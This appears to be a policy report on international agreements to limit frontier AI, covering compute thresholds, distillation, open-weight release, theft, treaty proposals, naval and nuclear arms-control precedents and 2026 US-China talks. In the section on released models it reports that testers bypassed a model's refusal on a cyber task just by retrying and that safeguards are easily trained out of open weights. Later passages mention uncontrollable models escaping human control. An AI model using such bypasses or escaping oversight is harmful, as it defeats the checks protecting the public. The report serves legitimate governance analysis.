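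Z.ai may have spent much more by 2026, and some of OpenAI's research had nothing to do with the abilities these tests measure. The calculation also compares whole research budgets, while the lag applies to individual models. Still, a twofold discrepancy suggests that followers save money in ways that an estimate of a = 3 doesn't include.

### Learning from what the leaders found

Developers who come later can start with what others have published. In 2019, OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2, but in 2023 it revealed almost none of this about GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues expect new methods to spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Scharre writes that outsiders can also improve algorithms by experimenting on smaller models, so secrecy at the leading companies would slow progress elsewhere but not stop it.

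Followers can skip many of the leaders' experiments even when the leaders don't share the details. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor can focus its efforts once it knows something is possible, or study a released model to work out how its developer built it.

Scharre's examples suggest that followers were getting faster at catching up before 2024. Open equivalents appeared 35 months after AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's protein-structure system), 14 months after GPT-3 and 7 months after GPT-3.5. The three systems are quite different, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but the 7-month lag is in line with those of 2026.

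### Distillation

Distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of a stronger model's training for the price of asking it a large number of questions.

Denain and Wu recount that Anthropic accused MiniMax of large-scale distillation, saying it had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. At an illustrative ten cents per exchange, the whole set would have cost $1.3 million, about 1 per cent of what MiniMax spent on research and development compute in a year.

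There is much less evidence about Z.ai. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because the model could have learned the name from AI-written text on the web.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation shortens the lag. A follower can copy only what appears in the stronger model's outputs. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on cyber exploits. That would make sense if Moonshot had relied on public versions of American models, because their safeguards block many requests for exploits. A leading developer can also limit distillation by closing suspicious accounts or by keeping its best model for internal use, though keeping the model internal means giving up revenue.

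### Released and stolen models

Users of an open-weight model don't have to pay to train it. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it used as benchmarks. V4-Pro did not get as far, but at that price an attacker could try many times.

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can also remove its safeguards. Scharre describes an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 that took only 19 hours of training to make. When V4-Pro refused one of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusal just by retrying a few times, without retraining the model.

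A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it, so one developer's decision can give a capability to everyone. This becomes more likely as costs fall and more developers can train such a model. If each of them had an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one would do so would be 27 per cent with three developers and 88 per cent with twenty.

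Theft could spread a capability even faster, because a thief might get a model before its release. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running one copy might take only a few dozen chips. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try to steal a model. They discuss theft only as a possibility, so it is harder to assess than distillation or open release.

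Distillation, open release and theft all depend on a model that another developer has trained. An agreement among the governments of the few leading developers could therefore slow the spread of capabilities by requiring those developers to protect their model weights, watch for distillation and keep certain models closed. To limit open release, the agreement would have to include China, because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. It would do little to slow the ordinary spread of ideas.

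### What happens to a compute threshold

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold misses more capable models. Suppose that negotiators set a limit at 10²⁶ FLOP because that is what some dangerous capability takes. The time before a developer could reach the same capability with much less compute depends on a:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
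|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

At the lowest rate in the table, the dangerous run would shrink in about two years to a size that satellites would probably miss.

This has already happened with the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 used about twice that much compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 used a little over half the threshold and DeepSeek's V3.2 used less than half, yet both scored far higher than GPT-4. The estimates might leave out some post-training compute, but a rule based on this number alone would cover GPT-4 and miss the two stronger models.

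Negotiators could lower the threshold each year to keep pace. With a = 3, a limit that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after four years. A run of that size costs about $2 million at the prices used earlier, so very many companies, universities and governments could afford one. Such runs would also be far harder for inspectors to detect, both in overhead imagery and in the records of a known site.

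Scharre sees a case for keeping the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP. He expected frontier runs to reach about 10²⁸ FLOP in the late 2020s and estimated that algorithms would then need about five years to bring the same performance down to 10²⁶. Until then, a fixed limit would cover anyone trying to copy those later models. It would also affect few developers, since he expected a run at the threshold to cost tens of millions of dollars throughout the 2020s. This argument is sensible if the worst dangers are still to come, but it doesn't address a capability that is already dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP. It also depends on his assumption that algorithms improve slowly, since at a = 60 the five years would shrink to a little over one.

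Scharre also recommends combining limits on compute with rules on models, such as export controls on some trained models. Such rules could cover a distilled or stolen model whose last round of training used too little compute to fall under the limits. Inspectors would need reliable tests of what a model can do, which they do not yet have.

Pilz and colleagues think that a joint pause on frontier training by leading developers would probably work only while few actors have access to the dangerous capability. The longer the pause lasted, the more outsiders could train an equivalent model. In the first row of the cost table, the cost of training falls from $1 billion to $11 million in three years, so a pause that began at $1 billion would by then have to hold back anyone with $11 million. The cost might fall more slowly if the pause also covered the leaders' experiments, since outsiders would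 then have fewer discoveries and no new models to copy.

### Whether early warning is enough

Supporters of an agreement among the leaders can reply that dangerous capabilities usually appear at the frontier first, so governments that watch the few largest developers would learn about a danger before it spread and have time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues make this argument themselves, and conclude that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks, at least for a time.

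Cybersecurity is the best example of how defenders can use the time before a capability spreads. A leading developer can use its model to find flaws in widely used software and have them fixed before attackers get a model of similar ability. It will also usually have more chips than the attackers, so it can search for longer. In April 2026, AISI saw two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, make some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. Kimi K3 came out three months later and was well behind the best models, so defenders had at least three months.

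Three months, or even seven, is not much time to prepare. A software company can release a fix within days, but hospitals and power companies often take far longer to install it. In biology, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would limit what someone could do with dangerous knowledge. These measures would require laws and the cooperation of suppliers in many countries. Governments could hardly arrange all that after the first warning, so they would have to begin before anyone had shown that the danger was real.

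Some warnings might never come, because developers can miss a dangerous ability in testing and users may discover it only after release. A few dangerous abilities may also first appear in models far from the frontier. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a millionth of the 10²⁶ limit, and that similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon. An agreement that covered only the largest training runs would miss such a model.

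Preparation also helps little where attack is much easier than defence. A model that can design a toxin may not be able to find a cure, and even a better model might not find one in time. Pilz and colleagues also raise the possibility of models that nobody can control. The leading developers could not safely use such a model for defence, and if they recognised the danger and stopped, other developers would still become able to build one. Early warning would then help only if governments used the time to prevent everyone else from training such a model, and each year they would have to monitor smaller training runs by more developers.

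## Proposed agreements and whom they would leave out

An agreement could cover only the few developers at the frontier, or it could try to stop everyone from training a dangerous model. Published proposals include both kinds, and they differ over who would decide. One is a ban led by the United States and China. Another is an inspection agency that American allies would back by controlling the supply of chips. A third has no treaty and relies on rivals deterring each other with threats of sabotage.

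### A ban led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the draft treaty, written by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group. By superintelligence they mean AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they fear it could cause human extinction. The draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP would need advance approval, and inspectors would have to see the code and data first. Developers could add at most 10²³ FLOP of training to models that existed before the treaty.

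These limits are far below current practice. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. At the prices used earlier, a training run at that limit costs $1.6 million, and the smallest run that would need approval costs about $16,000.

Because thousands of organisations can afford such runs, this ban depends on the small number of chipmakers and on tracking the chips they have sold, rather than on the small number of frontier developers. Within 120 days, each party would have to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to monitored sites.

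Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 50 per cent utilisation, using a faster, less precise number format. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier examples, the same chips would take nearly six years. They concede that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Because satellites would miss runs this small, governments would have to rely on sales records, police powers and informants.

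The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or chips easier to hide. Better methods keep reducing the compute a dangerous model needs, which is the main weakness of a fixed compute threshold. The ban would address this weakness, but it would be very intrusive. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The draft's commentary acknowledges that a few researchers working on a new approach with common hardware could be hard to detect.

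The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which would govern the treaty. Council decisions would have to be unanimous, and either member could veto the technical staff's decisions. Either member could also veto challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Each country could therefore block a visit to its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its intelligence agencies.

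If a state broke the rules or refused to join, the parties could use diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. Outsiders would also lose access to AI chips. If none of this worked, the parties could take stronger action to disrupt the project.

The United States and China might be enough to start this agreement, but they could not sustain it alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect that the two countries could persuade or pressure nearly every other state to join.

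The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a mixed precedent for that expectation. It has about 190 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. Scher and colleagues insist that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, so a similar record would be a failure by their standard. They also accept that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty now, and propose building up to it in stages.

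### An inspection agency backed by chip suppliers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting frontier training continue under supervision. Each country would first regulate its own developers. Before a training run above about 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer would notify its government and assess the risks, and regulators might eventually have to approve the run and the model's release. Governments would raise the threshold over time so it applied only to a few frontier systems.

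An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set common standards and check companies and data centres against them. It would begin with remote monitoring and might later send inspectors. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA did not agree on its model for inspections until 13 years after its founding.

The agency's power would come from a Secure Chips Agreement. The agreement's members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant, and would resume sales once the country complied. Stockpiling chips would not protect a country for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

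Belfield argues that suppliers of AI chips are in a stronger position than suppliers of nuclear technology. Each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A chip register could start with reports from only six companies, five of them American.

This plan needs much less new agreement than the ban, because the main chip-producing countries already cooperate on export controls. But Belfield thinks the agency would probably leave China out, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and fears of Chinese spying. The agency would then give the United States and China no assurance about each other. Daley's proposal that the two countries declare their large training runs would provide some of that assurance.

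The chip agreement would put little extra pressure on China, although Belfield points out that it would offer China a way to regain access to chips. In practice, it would most influence importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which he thinks might resent it.

Belfield assumes that progress at the frontier will keep depending on more compute. He accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers could easily spread training over many sites. As his threshold rose, it would also stop covering older capabilities that were still dangerous.

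### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how rival states might restrain each other without signing an agreement. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, others would sabotage its project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, physically attack its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

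Each government would use its own intelligence to decide which projects it could not tolerate, with no agreed compute limit or shared inspectors. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states make their threats clear in advance and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. They also want separate controls to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists.

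The idea depends on frontier projects needing large, vulnerable sites, and on governments knowing what happens inside them. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that watching a rival's progress is harder than the plan's supporters acknowledge. A government that misread the evidence might attack a data centre that was only serving customers, or wait too long. Like treaty inspectors, it would also have to act before the developer had trained and copied the model.

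Belfield is also more worried about threats of this kind. He writes that a state that expected to lose a race could accept its rival's dominance, seek an agreement, or threaten coercion, such as sanctions, cyberattacks or military strikes. He thinks institutions should make coercion less likely. The two positions are partly compatible, because deterrence succeeds only if nobody has to carry out the threat.

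A treaty would give governments a defined limit, an inspection procedure and a way to settle disputes before they resorted to force. Without one, only states with strong intelligence services and the means to sabotage a data centre would have any influence, and other countries could lose the services they rent from that data centre without having had a say. Attacks would still be possible under a treaty. Scher and colleagues even list as an advantage of moving chips into declared sites that other states could disable them more easily.

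### How an agreement would end

Treaties usually say how a party may leave but not what the parties must achieve before the restrictions can end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. These are some of the terms he found:

| Treaty | Duration | Notice for withdrawal |
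|---|---|---|
| START I, on American and Soviet nuclear weapons | 15 years, renewable for 5 | 6 months |
| New START, its later successor | 10 years, renewable for up to 5 | 3 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | No end date | 12 months, after the first 3 years |

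Arms control treaties often require a departing state to cite "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other parties still do not recognise its withdrawal.

An AI agreement would also need a way to loosen its limits if the technology became safer. Finke assumes governments would raise a compute limit in steps, and compares several conditions for raising it. A fixed date is easy to verify but is no evidence of safety, and developers could spend the last months preparing to resume. A period without serious AI incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because unrestricted models might behave differently. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents deliberately.

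Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness would be a more accurate guide, but researchers disagree on how to measure it. Finke considers asking a council of experts to judge, though governments might resist giving the council so much power. Another possible condition is that states first set up a joint global AI project. Any state whose participation was essential could then keep the limit in place by refusing to join.

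He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The conditions would need the parties' acceptance. If the parties had not accepted them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Scher and colleagues, by contrast, want restrictions to last as long as the danger does, possibly for decades. They suggest lifting them only after safety researchers have a record of solving such problems over several years. A state that wanted to resume development could refuse an extension under Finke's terms, whereas under the draft treaty the United States or China could keep the limits in place by refusing to change them. Governments unsure about the danger would probably find Finke's version easier to sign, but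 it could end in a renewed race after five years.

Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He derives this period from an example in which a state outside the agreement that was well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that state.

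The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the shortest actual time for a frontier data centre is about four. Finke chose a four-month notice period to be safe. That is fairly short for an international agreement, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86.

This reasoning depends on a high limit, which Finke assumes is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only a few hundred chips, which an outsider could put in an existing building, so construction time would be irrelevant. Finke acknowledges that data centres at the smallest restricted scale could take less time to build, and that reliable monitoring of outsiders' chips would also change the calculation.

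The notice period also determines how much warning the remaining members get. If a member gave four months' notice and then began the 84-day training run priced earlier, the others would have nearly seven months before it had a new model. That could be enough time to negotiate or impose sanctions, but probably not to build a large data centre in response.

If no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. When a treaty has no such clause, international law generally does not let a state withdraw without the other parties' consent. Some unforeseen fundamental changes are an exception, and Finke thinks the rise of a capable outsider might qualify. So an agreement that excludes capable states gives its members more reason, and perhaps more legal grounds, to withdraw.

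### States that bear the risk but do not build

If Brazil joined the draft treaty and one of its universities wanted to spend $20,000 on a training run, American and Chinese inspectors would have to visit the site and approve the run in writing. Brazil would have no vote on the limit and could take part in the council's discussions only by invitation. If it stayed out of the treaty, it would lose access to AI chips. Yet a catastrophe caused by AI could harm Brazilians as much as Americans.

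Scher and colleagues have a reasonable argument for applying the restrictions to every country, including the two that would give up the most. They believe that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They also argue that a small council could act quickly, and they would allow it to admit more members. Their case for applying the rules to Brazil is stronger than their case for denying it a vote on them.

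China has objected in principle to arrangements that divide countries in this way. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) holds that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. Belfield's chip agreement conflicts directly with these principles, and a council of two would be hard to reconcile with them. But the principles also serve China's interests while it is under American export controls, so they do not show whether China would turn down a seat on that council.

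Supporters of unequal treaties can point to the bargain in the NPT. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Belfield notes that critics still regard the treaty as an unfair division between states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not.

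An AI agreement could similarly offer access to chips and models in return for restraint, but it would be harder to separate peaceful uses from dangerous ones. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb, whereas one AI model may be able to both repair software and attack it. Belfield's plan also has no equivalent of the promise to disarm, because the leading countries would keep building better models. The draft treaty is fairer in this respect, since the United States and China would have to stop too, although they would keep the models they already had.

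### A joint project of middle-sized states

Some of the excluded states could try to become frontier developers themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a joint project for "bridge powers", countries with considerable talent and computing capacity but too little to stay at the frontier alone.

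Abecassis and colleagues argue that without a shared project, such countries must either depend on American or Chinese models, whose suppliers could cut off access or misuse their data, or use less AI and fall behind economically and militarily. Sharing a project makes financial sense because training a model costs the same however many countries use it.

One projection is that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the hardware for it about $21 billion. This assumes that the cost of a run grows 2.4-fold a year. At Epoch AI's current estimate of 3.5-fold, the run alone would cost about $21 billion.

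The European Union plans five sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, or at least 500,000 in total. If the chips were as fast as H100s, they could finish the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run priced earlier in about a month. But OpenAI alone was using more than three times as much compute at the end of 2025. The project could probably produce good models somewhat behind the frontier. Reaching the frontier would take much more money or better methods, and the memo calls for both.

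The memo's evidence on talent is also less encouraging than it first appears. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who have already moved to American companies and whom the project would have to persuade to return. A greater difficulty is that the project would in practice depend on American chips, which the United States could withhold.

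If the project succeeded, an agreement would need another party and would probably be harder to reach. But the members want the project partly because it would give them more bargaining power. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a project behind the frontier would help stop the United States or China from setting the rules alone.

If states get a vote only once they can build frontier AI, they have a reason to acquire that ability before negotiations begin. The United States and China might find it easier to give middle-sized states a vote early than to negotiate later with another frontier developer.

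Belfield would instead bring American allies into a project led by the United States. The countries would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but the American government would probably make the final decisions. The allies would have some leverage because they include the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, on which the chip supply chain depends. They could threaten to start their own project and withhold their resources from the American one. Belfield doubts that this threat would be fully credible, since the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence.

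### Leading companies and competition

Belfield sees it as an advantage that regulators could focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies. Competition authorities usually see such a concentrated market as a problem and try to make it easier for new companies to enter. If they succeeded in AI, for example by making cloud providers offer chips to all developers on equal terms, inspectors would have more developers to watch. A government's competition policy could therefore conflict with its treaty. Belfield does not discuss competition law.

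His plan could also protect the leading companies. Developers would need a regulator's approval to buy large numbers of chips, and a large company could afford the lawyers and safety tests more easily than a newcomer. Belfield replies that the rules would apply only to very expensive runs, for which compliance would be a small part of the cost. This defence is fair for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but weak for one of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would affect universities and start-ups.

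The draft treaty would also protect existing models from new competitors. Companies could keep selling the models they had, but nobody could train a better one, and a newcomer could not match them if doing so took more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Competition from open-weight models would limit what the leading companies could charge. These companies also need growth to pay for their computing contracts, so they would probably prefer licensing to a ban.

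Belfield's American-led project could eventually buy all the most advanced chips, which he estimates would reduce the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He argues that this would ease the pressure to cut corners on safety and make models harder to steal. He concedes that it would also concentrate power, discourage different approaches and require strong oversight by Congress and the courts. He ranks the joint project above private and purely national ones on legitimacy and safety, but this is his own judgement, and there is no comparable AI project to test it against.

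The best argument for accepting this concentration is that high costs would produce much of it anyway. An agreement could at least give elected governments more control over the few companies at the frontier. Companies could not easily arrange a pause among themselves, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. A government could change the law to permit a pause or order one itself.

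Scher and colleagues argue that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, and that this would endanger freedom more than the monitoring in their treaty. This argument is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon and think its owners could control it. Readers who doubt either point have more reason to worry about a system that tracks researchers and requires official permission for small training runs. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards, but these would depend on each government being willing to respect them.

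### Sharing the benefits

Benefit-sharing is the main concession on offer to states without frontier developers. Belfield would give his agency the same two duties as the IAEA, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks for misuse. The AI agency could train specialists, help countries build computing capacity and support projects in the public interest. He mentions a French proposal for a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI, an amount equal to about four days of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

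One argument for sharing AI's benefits is fairness, since people everywhere bear some of the risk. Belfield adds that treaties with poorer countries are often exchanges, in which those countries might receive a share of the benefits in return for access to genetic resources. In AI, poorer countries might offer data or help to prevent misuse on their territory, but he thinks researchers still need to work out how much bargaining power this would give those countries. The plan for a joint project of middle-sized states would share benefits mainly among its members, in some versions according to what each had contributed, so the poorest states could miss out again.

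The kind of access matters as much as the amount. If a country uses a model on servers abroad, the supplier can cut off access at any time. Belfield suggests that his proposed American-led project could instead give a copy of the model to a licensed organisation in each participating country. Access would then be more secure, but thieves would have more places to steal the model from and inspectors would have more sites to monitor.

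Guaranteeing access would also weaken enforcement. Belfield's chip agreement works because its members can stop supplying a country that breaks the rules, but a country that gives up its own frontier programme will want a guarantee that supplies will continue. Suppliers and recipients could reduce this conflict by agreeing in advance on the grounds for cutting a country off and by giving both groups a vote on whether it had broken the rules.

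## What small groups of powers have agreed: ships, missiles and AI

No government has adopted any of these proposals. Rival powers have agreed to limit other expensive and conspicuous technologies, and the terms they accepted are some guide to what might work for AI. But they have also failed to agree even when there were few parties and the technology was expensive and visible. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany were the main rivals in a race to build battleships, which were enormously expensive and impossible to hide. In 1912 Richard Haldane, a British minister, went to Berlin to look for a way to slow the race. The German government wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, Britain refused, and both sides kept building.

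### Five navies and a limit on battleships

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan had all planned fleets they could hardly afford or did not want to pay for. Japan's navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget, and Britain had large war debts. The United States could have outbuilt both, but Congress was reluctant to fund the ships it had authorised in 1916. That November Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 ships, 30 of them American. Twelve weeks later they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers.

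| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the parties agreed not to start any for ten years.

Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. American code-breakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases across much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for either navy to attack Japan. An AI agreement that left China with fewer chips could likewise compensate it with a concession on another issue.

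The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it began a new capital ship or carrier and how large the ship would be. Foreign naval officers could watch the shipyards and count the ships, but they could not weigh them. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went into dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British found it was well over its permitted weight. Inspectors would have much the same trouble with data centres, because it is easier to locate one than to measure its computing power.

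Competition soon moved to ships that the treaty did not count. The treaty allowed any number of cruisers as long as each stayed within 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than eight inches, and all five navies began building cruisers up to those limits. A conference in Geneva failed to limit their numbers in 1927. The United States, Britain and Japan finally agreed to limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines in 1930, but France and Italy stayed out of that part of the agreement. The American and Japanese navies also turned some of their unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which later proved decisive in the Pacific war. If an AI treaty counted only pre-training, developers would have a similar reason to put their compute into post-training and inference.

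Many Japanese officers found the ratio humiliating. Japan demanded equality, failed to get it, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which expired two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old weight limit. Foreign navies knew that Japan was building battleships but badly underestimated the size of this one.

Frontier AI shares several features that made the 1922 treaty possible. There are few competitors, the projects are very expensive, and a large data centre, like a battleship, takes long enough to build that others can notice. But the battleship limit saved governments money, whereas a limit on training would cost private companies revenue that they and their lenders are counting on. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes President Trump as being open to reasonable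 rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That attitude might change if investors stopped funding the AI race, as Congress was close to doing with the naval race in 1921.

### What satellites could count in 1972

American and Soviet negotiators began talks on strategic weapons in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles. They finished in May 1972 with two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two sites with up to 100 missile interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, and the agreement also limited submarines.

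Cost mattered here too, at least for the interceptors, which were expensive. Many scientists also doubted that they would work, and a Senate attempt to block the American system had failed by one vote in 1969.

The limit on launchers did not cover warheads, which satellites could not see, and the United States was already fitting three to each of its newest land-based missiles. The Soviet Union followed, and both countries added thousands of warheads during the 1970s while keeping to the limit. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never formally entered into force, tried to fix this by counting every missile of a given type as carrying several warheads once a country had tested that type with several. An AI agreement could use a similar rule, such as treating every chip at a large site as if it were training a model. That would be crude and would penalise companies that mostly run models for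 customers, but inspectors would not have to examine what the chips were doing.

AI again has two leading powers with large sites that satellites can watch, but the two are not roughly equal. The United States could accept fewer launchers in 1972 because it was ahead in bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not limit. In AI it leads in both chips and models, so China has less to trade within the field, though it has more to offer outside it. For example, China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, and the American government is still trying to restore the supply, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

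### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in the same spring, seems to contradict the prediction. Biological weapons are cheap, a laboratory is easy to hide, and dozens of states could make them. Yet more than 180 states have joined the convention, which bans the weapons completely.

The United States, the leading power, had lost very little by renouncing its own biological weapons programme in 1969. President Nixon's advisers thought the weapons added little to a country with nuclear arms, and that a cheap means of mass killing would mostly help weaker states.

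The convention lacked a way to check compliance. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a secret programme behind a civilian front that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Governments later spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

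So the number of parties and the visibility of their projects are a better guide to whether governments can check an agreement than to whether they will sign it. Frontier training is easier to check than a biological laboratory, though for any given capability this advantage shrinks as training costs fall. Nixon's reasoning may also apply to AI. Neither the United States nor China gains if a terrorist group gets a model that can help it make a weapon. The two governments could therefore agree to keep others from getting such models while still competing with each other, though each would find it hard to verify the other's compliance.

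### The United States and China since September 2026

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both sides announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

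*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese text has "AI". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it means fake. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese government did not use it. In American official texts, "super intelligence" now means AI of any kind, not only the smarter-than-human systems that Scher and colleagues want to ban. Negotiators would have to agree on what the term meant before using it in a treaty.

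Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States would not put on the brakes, and explained why he did not want to share more: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." CBS News reported that he put the American lead at a year or more and mentioned that some people say two. That is longer than the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models. His reasoning is what the earlier bargaining example predicts for a leader that expects to win.

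The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

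Xi and President Biden made a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, but its terms are vague. It could allow a commander to approve a whole campaign and let software choose each target, or require a commander to confirm every strike. When reporters asked what minimum safeguards would involve, Trump replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o AI*.

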